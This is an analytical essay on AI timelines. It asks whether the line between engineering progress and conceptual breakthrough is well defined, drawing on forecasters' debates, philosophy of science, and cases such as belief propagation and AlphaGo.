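# Whether the line between engineering progress and conceptual breakthrough in AI is well defined

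## The dispute over what AI progress still needs

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, though forecasters differ on the exact definition. Forecasts of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive, called timelines, often depend on a judgement about what kind of work is left. Engineering progress comes from applying, combining and refining known methods, and companies can usually get more of it by spending more. A conceptual breakthrough requires an idea that the known methods do not contain, and it is much less clear that spending more will produce one. These are working definitions. People disagree about whether they mark a real boundary and about which side of it the remaining work falls on, and the answers can move a forecast by a decade or more.

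Two writers on AI risk, Tsvi and Abram Demski, encountered this problem in 2025. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi understood Demski to put the chance of a rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029 at around 50%, and set out to argue that AGI is not extremely likely even within ten years. Demski admitted to being swayed by other people's views. Demski's median date for superintelligence (the date by which it seems as likely as not to have arrived) was decades away after conversations with Tsvi, but less than ten years away after conversations with Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster with short timelines.

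Tsvi and Demski both thought that the language models of the day did badly at novel and creative tasks and needed far more data than a person to learn the same thing. They also thought that a human who knew everything the models knew would do much more with it. Tsvi took these faults as signs that important ideas were missing, while Demski thought the companies' continuing improvements would probably remove the faults.

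### How the systems are made

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. It passes an input through layers of simple arithmetic that use those numbers, and produces a prediction or an action. During training, a procedure compares the output with the result the developers want, shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The architecture is the pattern of operations, which stays fixed while training changes the numbers. Most current language models use some version of the transformer, an architecture from 2017. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training uses. Developers can increase it fairly directly by buying more chips, which lets them train a larger network, use more data, or both.

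Demski proposed a limit on what each stage of a language model's training can achieve. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of mostly human writing. Pretraining alone can at best reach the level of what people can produce in quantity. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI added for ChatGPT in 2022, steers a model towards answers that people prefer, so the limit rises to people's ability to tell a better answer from a worse one. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, followed in September 2024. Their developers give them tasks whose answers a program can check, then train them on the attempts that succeed. Human judgement no longer sets the limit on such tasks, and Demski expected some of the gain to carry over to others. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed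 sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them.

Demski called RLHF and the reasoning models two big pivots in four years and saw no reason to expect fewer in the next four. This differs slightly from the view that only engineering remains, because Demski thought the companies would still have to innovate and had shown that they could. Someone else might call the reasoning models a conceptual breakthrough, and would then conclude from the same history that breakthroughs come every couple of years under heavy spending.

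Tsvi thinks more parts are missing, because a very strong mind takes many algorithmic ideas. Evolution found its ideas through an immense search with rich feedback on how well each design worked, whereas human researchers have only a few, and those are not very impressive. Tsvi also complained that people with short timelines rely on an unstated premise that because models keep succeeding at new tasks, they will soon succeed at truly novel ones. That induction needs justification. During a live debate between Tsvi and Demski, an attendee named Mateusz compared Demski's position to a game of whack-a-mole, in which a new shortcoming appears whenever somebody fixes one. Demski answered that capability researchers can miss as often as they like and swing again. That is a good answer if repeated attempts can fix the shortcomings, but Tsvi doubts that they can.

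One of their shared observations is now out of date. Demski reported in 2025 that a model asked to prove a new theorem would typically produce a plausible proof with a basic logical error. By November 2026, an AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each, in 88 hours, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). The idea that something is missing has survived in another form. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. This may be the same gap Tsvi had in mind, or a new one chosen after the old one closed. It is hard to tell without a definition of what is missing.

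### The resource argument

The reasoning that connects a missing idea to a long timeline has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Money and computing power speed up engineering.
2. They speed up insight much less.
3. AGI needs an insight that nobody yet has.
4. So abundant money and computing power will not bring AGI soon.

"Insight" here is whatever a conceptual breakthrough requires and engineering does not.

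Hardly anyone disputes that more resources speed up engineering, though the return is less than proportional. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the blogger Karthik Tadepalli (2026) cites a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which overall progress runs only 1.24 times as fast when the compute available for experiments grows at twice its usual level.

The claim about insight is more contested. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, defended something like it in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a September discussion between three researchers. According to 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese account of the discussion, O'Neill distinguished research towards a clear, measurable target from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the target beforehand. His example was the origin of the GPT models. DeepMind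 had been trying to solve intelligence through games, but Alec Radford of OpenAI chose to have a network predict the next piece of text. O'Neill credited that leap to human intuition and thought no optimisation process would have produced it. This raises the fear that progress will stall because it needs a new kind of method that existing AI systems cannot help to invent.

Patel takes the opposite view in a November essay, arguing that deep learning has not needed much new theory in a decade and a half. Patel argues that it has advanced through persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and that AI systems are already very good at both. The main example comes from the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who believes that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If the components were available for two years, a larger search might well have found the combination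 sooner, and compute now makes a larger search possible. But the example also supports the other side, since an active field had the components for two years and did not combine them. Douglas is also judging in hindsight.

Cindy Wu objected that progress on a metric requires having the metric first, and that turning fuzzy concepts into something measurable is most of the work of making AGI. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answered with tests that do not depend on any particular method, such as how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a system that has read nothing later than 1700 can work out general relativity. Such tests would show that a new idea works once somebody has it, and they make it easier to try many ideas. They do not supply the ideas, so Wu's objection still partly stands.

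Even if both sides accept all four lines as worded, the argument works only if a single meaning of "insight" makes both the premise about money and the premise about AGI true. If an insight is an idea that no amount of well-funded searching would turn up sooner, then money can't speed it up by definition. But the faults of present models show at most that something has to change, which gives little reason to think AGI needs an idea of that sort. If an insight is instead any method that present systems lack, AGI very probably does need some. The premise about money then looks weak, because reasoning models used a method that earlier systems lacked, and a rich company produced them within two years of ChatGPT.

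Even a stable distinction between engineering and insight would not be enough for forecasting. If people can recognise an insight only after it has worked, nobody can say today whether the remaining work contains one. The argument could be sound, but no forecaster could know that yet.

Even if money will not bring AGI soon, AGI could still come soon, because researchers could find a crucial missing idea next month. To predict a long timeline, a forecaster must also estimate how many ideas are missing and how often researchers find such ideas. Tsvi's view that a strong mind takes many of them supports a long timeline, because a single missing idea mostly makes the date uncertain, while a dozen that researchers must find one after another make a long wait likely.

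The opposite, optimistic argument is that AGI is near because only engineering remains and there is plenty of money to pay for it. This argument depends on the same distinction between engineering and breakthroughs, so it has the same problem. Another weakness is that engineering can be slow. Someone may think no breakthrough is necessary and still expect a long wait, because they think there is a great deal to build and investors may lose patience before it is finished.

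### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has some of the shortest current timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, provided nobody substantially slows development on purpose. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median of 2040 for full automation. In a debate published on November 27, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion (a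 loop in which AI speeds up AI research) that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo, who argued the other side, put the chance of the explosion above 50%. Both camps have changed their forecasts considerably in a short time. When Patel interviewed Erdil in 2025, the opening segment was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, but within a year the November update made the group's forecasts much earlier.

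Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether better AI, working with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed real-world data, can keep making AI research more efficient through many rounds of improvement. Erdil's longer forecast does not depend on a missing idea. Tadepalli likewise reports that people with long timelines usually dispute a later step. An AI might surpass every human at AI research and still lack the data to surpass experts in other fields. The resource argument is therefore only one argument for a long timeline, and by late 2026 it may not be the most common one among people who follow the field closely.

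Even so, this newer debate still relies on the old distinction. Kokotajlo expects limitations such as the models' need for large amounts of data to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI research accelerates. Tsvi had listed the same need as evidence that the basic ideas are missing. If Tsvi is right, Kokotajlo's forecast assumes that automated researchers will find those ideas, and O'Neill is unsure they can.

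### Three separate questions

If the line between engineering progress and conceptual breakthrough is well defined, two people who know the full history of an advance, and have no forecast to defend, should classify it the same way. Reasoning models seem hard to classify this way. One person could call them engineering because they apply reinforcement learning, a decades-old method, to language models, while another could call them a breakthrough because they showed that a model can learn to reason from checkable answers alone.

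The distinction between engineering progress and conceptual breakthrough may be well defined yet impossible to apply before an advance has proved itself. A winning lottery ticket, for example, has an exact definition that doesn't help anybody pick one. If conceptual breakthroughs are like that, historians could use the term freely but forecasters could not. Evidence on this point has to come from judgements that people made before the results were in.

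Forecasters can apply the distinction between engineering progress and conceptual breakthrough unevenly, even if it is clear and usable. Someone who expects AGI soon can classify every past success as engineering and conclude that the remaining work will be engineering too. Someone who expects it much later can say that each open problem requires a new insight, then reclassify the problem as engineering once somebody solves it. Either habit would make a forecaster's use of the distinction poor evidence about when AGI will arrive, though it would not show that the distinction is meaningless.

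## Definitions of a conceptual breakthrough

Writers on forecasting, engineering and the history of science have drawn the line between engineering and breakthrough, or a similar line, in at least five ways. They look at the kind of work a problem needs, the principle behind a design, how scientists' concepts change, how much difference an advance makes, or whether more money would have brought it sooner. Most of these writers wanted to explain past inventions and discoveries, so they did not particularly need a test that works early. Forecasters do, and the definitions vary a lot in how soon anyone can apply them.

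### Grind and insight

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, distinguished problems that need grind from problems that need insight. Grind means "the application of hard work and resources to a problem", with confidence that these will be enough. A problem needs insight when hard work alone will not solve it and "new, unexpected ideas are needed". They add in a footnote that the difference is one of degree.

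Their example of grind is Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Many engineers in many fields contribute to it, and their efforts average out to fairly predictable growth. Managers also often estimate the length of ordinary projects quite well, as long as they aren't working on those projects themselves. Their example of insight is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had studied for well over a century without proving. If building a true AI resembles proving the Riemann hypothesis, they argued, forecasts of when it will arrive should have much larger error bars.

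Armstrong and colleagues thought that forecasters should not assume grind will be enough just because it is easier to forecast, and that they first have to make a good case for it. Few people, in their view, had done so convincingly. One example they gave of a convincing case was the work on whole brain emulation, a plan to scan a human brain and simulate it on a computer.

Anybody can apply this definition on the day an idea appears, or years before, because it concerns a goal and what people expect reaching it to take. But people can be confident and wrong. In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth summer project, which gave artificial intelligence its name, thought that ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. They were as expert as anybody could be at the time, and Armstrong and colleagues judged that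 their proposal would have seemed the most reliable estimate available, but it turned out to be badly wrong. If grind only requires confidence, the Dartmouth problems were grind in 1955. Requiring the confidence to be justified would mean that nobody could tell whether they were grind until much later.

A problem can apparently go from needing insight to needing only more resources as the methods for attacking it change. In 2014, nobody had good reason to think that more resources would produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it was a fair example of a problem that needed insight. Once AI systems can prove one hard theorem after another, someone might reasonably expect computing power to be enough for a problem of that kind.

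### New principles in design

Historians of engineering have looked more closely at the design and what the designer knew. Edward Constant, in a history of the turbojet, defined normal technology as a technological community's usual work of improving the accepted tradition or applying it under "new or more stringent conditions". Walter Vincenti, in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), extended this to design. An engineer doing normal design knows from the start how the device works, what features it usually has, and that such a device will probably do the job. Before the turbojet, aircraft engine designers took for granted a petrol-fuelled, four-stroke piston engine and even the arrangement of its cylinders. They worked on saving weight and fuel or getting more power. In radical design, the engineer largely does not know how to arrange the device, or even how it will work, and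 has no reason to presume success.

This test depends on what the designer knows at the start, so an observer could apply it before the design is finished, and a radical design that fails still counts as radical. Normal design can also involve considerable invention, and Vincenti accepted that some designs fall between the two categories.

The economist Brian Arthur located the novelty in the technology rather than in the designer's mind. *The structure of invention* (Arthur, 2007) defines a technology as any means to a human purpose, which includes algorithms as well as machines. Each technology rests on a base principle, the idea of using some effect for that purpose. For example, the reflection of radio waves off metal is an effect, and using the echoes to detect aircraft is a principle. A radically novel technology is one that "achieves a purpose by using a new or different base principle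 than used before". Radar qualifies because earlier methods of detecting aircraft over the horizon relied on sound. Watt's steam engine does not, because it added a separate condenser to Newcomen's engine but kept the same principle. The principle only has to be new for that purpose, and Arthur admits that people can often argue about whether it is.

Whether an advance counts as an invention or an improvement also depends on whether one considers the whole technology or one of its components. In Arthur's account, each component of a technology is itself a technology with its own purpose and principle. Watt's condenser might then count as an invention for the purpose of condensing steam without cooling the cylinder, even though the engine as a whole was only an improvement.

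Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, wanted to explain why established companies sometimes fail after apparently minor changes in technology. They thought that the usual choice between "incremental" and "radical" ran two questions together. One is whether an innovation overturns the core concepts behind a product's components, such as the decision to drive a fan with an electric motor. The other is whether it changes the way the components fit together. Most of their examples start from a company that makes large ceiling fans:

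| | Core concepts stay | Core concepts change |
|---|---|---|
| **Links between components stay** | Incremental: a better blade or a stronger motor | Modular: a digital dialling device replaces an analogue one in a telephone |
| **Links between components change** | Architectural: a portable fan | Radical: central air conditioning |

Henderson and Clark did not claim that every innovation fits neatly into one of their four categories, but the architectural category still complicates the ordinary distinction between engineering and breakthroughs. If engineering includes combining known methods, a portable fan is engineering. But Arthur, following several American writers of the 1920s and 1930s, treats combination as central to invention. If new technologies are generally new combinations of old ones, an advance that "only combined existing ideas" could still be a breakthrough. One would have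 to ask whether the combination works by a new principle.

An expert can apply both tests on the day a design appears by comparing it with earlier designs, but experts do not always know about those designs.

### Changes in concepts

A different tradition starts from science, where the product is an understanding of the world. Its best-known work is by the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who used "paradigm" to mean the set of methods, concepts and model problems that a field shares. Within a paradigm, scientists do what Kuhn called normal science, in which they solve the puzzles the paradigm supplies and, according to the chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, do not aim at novelty. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* describes scientific revolutions as "non-cumulative developmental episodes" in which an incompatible new paradigm replaces all or part of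 an older one.

"Incompatible" is a strong condition. Physicists can derive equations that look like Newton's from Einstein's theory, provided the bodies move slowly compared with light. Kuhn denied that this makes Newton's theory a special case of Einstein's, because words such as "mass" mean different things in the two theories. Newtonian mass is conserved, while Einstein's can turn into energy. In Kuhn's view, Einstein replaced the network of concepts through which physicists saw the world, without adding any new objects.

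A revolution in this sense can be small. X-rays overturned a paradigm for physicists who worked on radiation, but astronomers could accept them as one more discovery. In a postscript, Kuhn wrote that the community involved might have fewer than twenty-five members. So two people who know the full history of an advance can disagree about whether it was revolutionary, and both be right, because they belong to different fields.

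Nobody can apply this definition when an idea first appears, because it requires one paradigm to replace another, and Kuhn recognised no standard for that higher than "the assent of the relevant community", which takes time to form. The definition also fits algorithms awkwardly, because they cannot contradict each other as theories can, and engineers may go on using both an old algorithm and a new one. However, researchers' beliefs about which problems are worth solving and what counts as a solution can conflict. Kuhn included those beliefs in a paradigm, so a new algorithm might be part of a revolution if it changed them.

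The philosopher Paul Thagard offered a finer scale. Thagard (1990) argued that conceptual change comes in degrees, with a fundamental reorganisation of concepts at the extreme, and illustrated this with the history of the concept of an acid. In a version that Thagard published in 1992, a person's concepts form a network with several sorts of link. A link may record that a canary is a kind of bird, that a beak is part of a bird, that canaries are yellow, or that Tweety is a canary. Bozdag and De Benedetto (2022), in *Taking Up Thagard's Challenge*, list the possible changes to such a network from the mildest to the most radical, merging two sorts of rule that Thagard had kept apart:

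1. Adding an instance: that blob in the distance is a whale.
2. Adding a rule: whales eat sardines.
3. Adding a part: whales have spleens.
4. Adding a kind: a dolphin is a kind of whale.
5. Adding a concept, such as "sound wave".
6. Collapsing kinds: Darwin abandoned an earlier distinction between species and varieties.
7. Reorganising the hierarchy: Darwin moved humans in among the animals.
8. Switching trees: Darwin classified organisms by their evolution instead of their form.

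Thagard held that standard logical models of belief revision could represent only the addition of new instances and new rules, because the other changes on the list affect many links at once. Bozdag and De Benedetto responded with a model that revises whole networks of concepts. It can reproduce every change on the list except tree-switching, which alters how people interpret the entire network.

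A reader can apply Thagard's scale sooner than Kuhn's definition. Once an idea is written down, the reader can draw the network of concepts before and after it. Comparing the two shows how much the idea would change the thinking of someone who accepted it, but not whether anyone will. Two readers could reasonably choose different concepts and links to draw.

### The size of the effect

In everyday speech, a breakthrough is often just an advance that made a large difference. OpenABM's *The Adder Model 1.0.0*, a description of a computer model of innovation, reports a similar view of radical innovations, which lead to much further development and often become the foundation of new industries. People see them as major conceptual breakthroughs that came from luck or genius, but according to the description, closer study shows that they cover a far shorter conceptual distance than this view suggests.

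In many cases, an innovation's effect does not match the novelty of its idea. Arthur cites Watt's condenser as proof that an improvement can matter more economically than a pure invention. Henderson and Clark recount that in the mid-1970s, Xerox's competitors introduced small, reliable copiers that required little new science or engineering. Xerox had invented the core technologies, yet it took almost eight years to introduce a competitive machine and lost half its market share in that time. Many new principles also never lead to a successful product.

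Nobody can apply this definition on the day an idea appears, because people can only predict the idea's effect at that point. The definition would also be of little use in the argument about timelines. If AGI arrives, the last step before it will have had an enormous effect, so that step would count as a breakthrough even if it consisted of running a familiar method on a larger computer. "AGI needs a breakthrough" then becomes almost trivially true and gives no reason to expect a delay.

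### What more money would have changed

On the counterfactual definition, an advance is a conceptual breakthrough if more money and staff would not have brought it much sooner. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, relied on this idea in an online exchange about forecasts with Daniel Kokotajlo and others, though he did not offer it as a formal definition. He doubted that researchers with abundant compute and automated engineering assistants would have found certain ideas any earlier.

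To make this exact, suppose that an idea arrived in year *T*, and that with *R* times the resources it would have arrived in year *T(R)*. The idea is a breakthrough if the time saved, *T* − *T(R)*, is small. To apply this definition, someone has to choose *R*, specify the resources and when they become available, and decide how many years count as small. People who make these choices differently can disagree about whether an idea was a breakthrough even if they agree about its history.

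This reading of "insight" makes the resource argument's premise about money true by definition. Under the other definitions, the premise is an empirical claim that needs evidence, since a large, well-funded search might quickly find a new principle or a reorganisation of concepts.

The counterfactual definition concerns only past events, so in one sense people can apply it on the day an idea appears. But they have to judge what would have happened in a history that nobody observed. Armstrong and colleagues proposed a related exercise for testing forecasting models, which involves imagining that the past had gone slightly differently and asking whether the model would still have held. They presented it as a way to locate disagreements, and it probably cannot do much more than that here. One such disagreement is over whether researchers could have had the transformer two years earlier. Evidence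 can also turn up long after an idea appears, as it did for the example Byrnes chose.

### The case of belief propagation

Byrnes's example was belief propagation, an algorithm for computing probabilities on a network. Suppose thirty yes-or-no facts depend on one another, such as a patient's diseases and symptoms, and a doctor has observed a few of them. The direct way to find the probability of one disease is to add up the probabilities of all the combinations that include it, and thirty such facts have about a billion combinations. Belief propagation instead treats the facts as points in a network, with links between those that influence each other directly. It passes messages along the links, each a pair of numbers recording how well "yes" and "no" at the receiving end fit the evidence on the sending side. If the network has no loops, it has 29 links, and one message in each direction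 gives the exact probability of every fact, for a total of 58 short calculations. If there are loops, the same evidence can travel round a loop and be counted twice, so the answer is only approximate, though often good.

Robert Gallager published a form of this in 1962 for a different purpose, correcting errors in messages sent over noisy channels. In Gallager's codes, certain small groups of bits must contain an even number of ones. In a group of three, for example, the received signal might give the first bit a 0.9 probability of being a one, the second 0.2 and the third 0.4. For the total to be even, the third bit must be a one exactly when the first two differ. They differ with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Combining this with the third bit's own 0.4 raises its probability of being a one to about 0.65, so a one is now more likely than a zero, whereas the signal alone made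 a zero more likely. Each bit belongs to several groups, and the decoder repeats the step across all of them.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, arrived at the algorithm in 1982 as a general way to reason with probabilities. Byrnes argued that a lack of compute had not delayed it, because it can run on a 1960s mainframe or even an abacus. Social scientists had also been collecting data since the 1800s that it could have helped to analyse. Both the need and the means existed, so the idea itself must have been missing.

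Radford Neal, a statistician and computer scientist, replied that the idea had not been missing, since Gallager had it around 1960. Neal had recognised in 1996 that the two methods were the same, and published on Gallager's codes with David MacKay. He concluded that AI might speed up research just by linking ideas that people already have. *Scientific Revolutions*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asks whether people usually call a development revolutionary because they do not understand its history well enough. In this case, some missing history did make Pearl's idea look more isolated than it was.

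The story has three steps, and the definitions classify them differently:

| Definition | Gallager's decoder, 1962 | Pearl's method, 1982 | Seeing that they match, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grind or insight | Insight | Insight, though the answer was in print | Insight, though both papers were in print |
| Normal or radical design | Depends on what Gallager knew at the start | Depends on what Pearl knew at the start | Does not apply |
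| New principle for the purpose | Yes | Yes | No |
| Components and links | Architectural | Architectural | Does not apply |
| One paradigm replaces another | No | Perhaps, over some years | No |
| Degree of conceptual change | A new concept | A new concept | A new kind that unites two old ones |
| Large effect | Not for about thirty years | Yes | Yes |
| More resources would not have helped much | Unknown | Disputed | Disputed |

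Some of these verdicts are rough. Henderson and Clark wrote about manufactured products, and their table applies here only if one treats the rules of probability as old components arranged in a new way. The verdict on Pearl is "perhaps" because many AI researchers at the time handled uncertainty with improvised scores. Pearl's work helped make probability respectable in the field, but the algorithm was only one part of that.

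The definitions differ most over Pearl. Under Arthur's definition, Gallager's paper doesn't affect whether Pearl's work counts as a breakthrough, because the principle had not been used for general reasoning before, and one algorithm can amount to two inventions. Under the counterfactual definition, the paper might reverse the verdict, because from 1962 onwards somebody with enough readers could have found the method in a journal instead of inventing it.

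The 1996 recognition that two methods were the same does not fit Arthur's definition, because it produced no new calculation and therefore no new principle. On Thagard's scale, however, it is a clear case of coalescence, which *Conceptual Changes (Thagard)*, a page of quotations from the systems-science society ISSS, describes as adding a broader kind that links two things previously thought distinct. Another participant in the exchange with Byrnes thought the real breakthrough was combining the two methods. Gallager had accepted approximate answers but applied the method only to decoding. Pearl saw that it was general but insisted on exact answers, so he used it only on networks without loops. Combining their approaches gave an approximate method for many kinds of problems.

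Judging breakthroughs by their effect gives the oddest result, because it makes Gallager's paper a minor contribution for three decades and an important one afterwards, even though the text stayed the same.

Whether belief propagation was a breakthrough in the counterfactual sense remains in dispute because the history supports both sides. Gallager had the method first, which suggests that the idea was within reach much earlier than Byrnes supposed. On the other hand, coding theorists and AI researchers had the two halves in print for fourteen years after 1982, with steadily better computers, and the connection still took until the 1990s. More chips would not obviously have helped anyone notice it, although they would have helped with Gallager's original purpose, since decoding long messages as they arrive takes fast hardware. More researchers might have helped a little, if some of them had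 read both literatures. The participant who praised the combination imagined a third resource, an AGI in the 1960s that could assign one copy of itself to every published paper and ask each copy whether its paper bore on the problem. That would very likely have found Gallager's method. The answer therefore depends on whether the extra resources are chips, people, or machines that can read every published paper.

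## Whether the difference is one of kind, of degree or of description

Two people can agree on every fact about belief propagation and still disagree about whether it was engineering progress or a conceptual breakthrough. A term can be badly defined because it is vague, ambiguous or relative, and some of these faults are more serious than others. So the disagreement is a reason to drop the distinction only if the fault behind it is serious enough.

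### Vague, ambiguous and relative terms

A vague term has clear cases and borderline ones. Noon is day and midnight is night, but nobody can name the second at which one becomes the other. An ambiguous term has several definitions, as "bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. A relative term applies only with respect to some background. A passenger sitting on a moving train is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the track, and it makes no sense to ask which of these is the real answer.

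A vague distinction can still be useful. No particular height makes a person tall, yet a basketball coach who recruits tall players will do better than one who ignores height. A vague term causes trouble when most of the cases people care about are borderline, or when an argument depends on a sharp threshold.

The resource argument does not need a sharp line between engineering and insight. Suppose AGI is ten years of work away at the present pace. With automated engineers, researchers could do four years of that work five times as fast, three years of it twice as fast, and the last three no faster. If they have to do everything in sequence, the ten years shrink to 0.8 + 1.5 + 3 = 5.3 years. This calculation does not require classifying the work that goes twice as fast, which is neither clearly engineering nor clearly insight.

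Ambiguity is more dangerous, because two people can argue without noticing that they mean different things. "Breakthrough" is ambiguous, since the definitions classify Pearl's work so differently. A speaker can fix ambiguity by choosing a definition, and relativity by naming the background. Relativity remains a problem only when nothing favours one background over another, because a forecaster can then choose the verdict by choosing the background.

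### The exchange between Kokotajlo and Byrnes

Byrnes brought up belief propagation in a discussion that began in December 2024, when somebody asked for the strongest arguments that AGI is very close. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave roughly even odds that models would reach the top of RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research engineering, by the end of 2025, and thought AI could plausibly be speeding up algorithmic progress about fivefold within a few years after that. Byrnes objected that the RE-Bench tasks do not involve inventing new paradigms or concepts. If AGI needs those, AI might soon automate only the less important part of AI research.

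Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague, doubted that a distinction between old and new paradigms would survive "philosophical inspection or continued ML progress". Kokotajlo thought it resembled older questions, such as whether language models truly understand or merely parrot, and whether they can extrapolate or merely interpolate. Another participant was unconvinced without an argument about the distinction itself, and still thought the extrapolation question was a good one. The objection is fair, because a resemblance to disappointing distinctions is a reason to suspect this one but does not show what is wrong with it.

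Kokotajlo's follow-up questions were more useful. He asked whether the distinction is a binary or a dimension and, if it is a dimension, how anyone can measure progress along it or know that models have not already made some. He also asked whether, if models have made none, anything besides the need for a new paradigm could explain that. His reason for asking was that experts had repeatedly declared that language models would need a new paradigm to do something, and the models had then done it a year or two later. The other participant replied that such surprises do not show that current methods will produce AGI within two or three years, which is a much more specific prediction.

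Another commenter denied that engineering ingenuity and scientific discovery differ in kind, at least in AI. Byrnes conceded most of this, admitting to having described a spectrum as a binary and to not knowing what, if anything, separates engineering from science in AI. But Byrnes still thought that research ranges from grunt work to ingenuity, and that AI might become steadily less useful towards the ingenious end. Making AI more useful there might itself take a lot of ingenuity, which would create a chicken-and-egg problem. Someone else compared this with ordinary automation, which has done far more for making clocks than for cutting hair.

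The concession barely weakens Byrnes's argument, since a gradual decline in AI's usefulness could delay AGI just as a sudden one could. But it doesn't answer Kokotajlo's question about measurement. Nobody in the exchange proposed a unit of ingenuity. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 were progress along the spectrum or showed that theorem-proving had been closer to grunt work than people thought.

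Lifland also argued that conceptual and engineering work are hard to separate. If researchers could run experiments very cheaply, they would probably find more new paradigms in a given time. In the ten-year example, the three years assumed not to speed up would then also shrink, though perhaps not by much.

### Toulmin's objection to Kuhn

Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions met a similar objection. In a 1970 essay, *Does the Distinction between Normal and Revolutionary Science Hold Water?*, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin compared Kuhn to the early nineteenth-century geologists who explained breaks in the fossil record by sudden catastrophes. As they studied more rock, they had to assume more and smaller catastrophes, until a catastrophe was hard to tell from ordinary change. Toulmin expected closer study to break scientific revolutions down in the same way, into series of "micro-revolutions",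 because scientists modify their concepts all the time. The difference between normal and revolutionary science would then be one of degree.

Kuhn, who already allowed that revolutions could be small, replied in the same volume that Toulmin had misread the geology. Geologists came to recognise two kinds of change, gradual and sudden, he argued, and they do not treat a tidal wave as a special case of erosion just because both have natural causes. Kuhn's distinction is relative to a community, but he denied that it is only a matter of degree.

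The reply holds only if two different processes are at work. Earthquakes come in every size, from imperceptible tremors to disasters, but they differ from erosion in their mechanism. So medium-sized advances in AI do not refute Byrnes, any more than medium-sized earthquakes refute Kuhn. But Byrnes would have to identify a mechanism behind the ingenious advances that is missing from the rest. The commenter who disagreed thought there was only one process: people look at a problem, think hard, try something and publish the results, and everyone remembers the attempts that turned out well.

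### AlphaGo

Byrnes had given AlphaGo as an example of foundational work. AlphaGo was DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one. DeepMind built it in stages, the first of which Irpan (2016) summarises:

1. The developers trained two networks on expert games to predict the next move. One was small and fast, and the other was large and more accurate.
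2. They improved the large network by having it play against versions of itself.
3. They used positions from such games to train another network, which estimated who was going to win.
4. During a match, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search explored possible continuations. It used the large network to suggest moves, judged the resulting positions with the winner-predicting network and with quick simulated games, and spent more time on the lines that looked good.

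The commenter who denied a difference in kind pointed out that earlier game-playing programs had used self-play and the kinds of tree search and network found in AlphaGo. DeepMind combined them and discovered that the combination worked astonishingly well. The commenter called that clever and tasteful engineering, and a breakthrough only in retrospect.

Some people who wrote about AlphaGo at the time agreed that much of it was familiar. Irpan wrote in January 2016 that there had been "a clear roadmap of what needed to happen", but still found the result exceptionally impressive. John Langford noted in *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI* that researchers had known for a decade that Monte Carlo tree search worked unusually well in Go. Both wrote after DeepMind had succeeded, when a roadmap is easier to see.

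People confidently put AlphaGo at opposite ends, whereas one would expect them to hesitate over a borderline case. In another online discussion, somebody called AlphaGo "absolutely science" because it combined known components in a new way that expanded people's knowledge of what is possible. The other commenter had described it in almost the same way but given it the opposite label. The two may just disagree about whether a new combination can be a breakthrough, which would make this a case of ambiguity.

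Whether AlphaGo looks like a conceptual breakthrough also depends on what it is compared with. Next to the Go programs of 2014, it looks like a strong combination of techniques that other people were already trying. The computer scientist Michael Nielsen compared it with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue's technology had turned out to be useful for little besides chess, and Nielsen expected AlphaGo to matter more widely. Compared with Deep Blue, AlphaGo did use a new principle, because it had learned to judge positions, whereas Deep Blue judged them by rules that its programmers had largely written by hand.

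Langford was unsure whether the method would extend to board games in which tree search worked less well. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned entirely from self-play, beat the leading chess program. So AlphaGo's combination of methods was more general than the record of tree search had suggested, and anyone who classified AlphaGo by listing its parts would probably have underestimated it.

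### Searching a larger space

The philosopher Margaret Boden gave the best-known argument for a difference in kind in *The Creative Mind* (1990). She described a style of thought as a conceptual space, a set of possibilities that certain rules generate. Exploratory creativity finds new things that the rules already permit, such as another tune in a familiar musical style. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas they could not have had before. One of Boden's examples is the chemist August Kekulé, who is said to have realised that the carbon atoms in benzene form a closed ring. Chemists had been looking for open chains, and they would not have found a ring by examining more of them.

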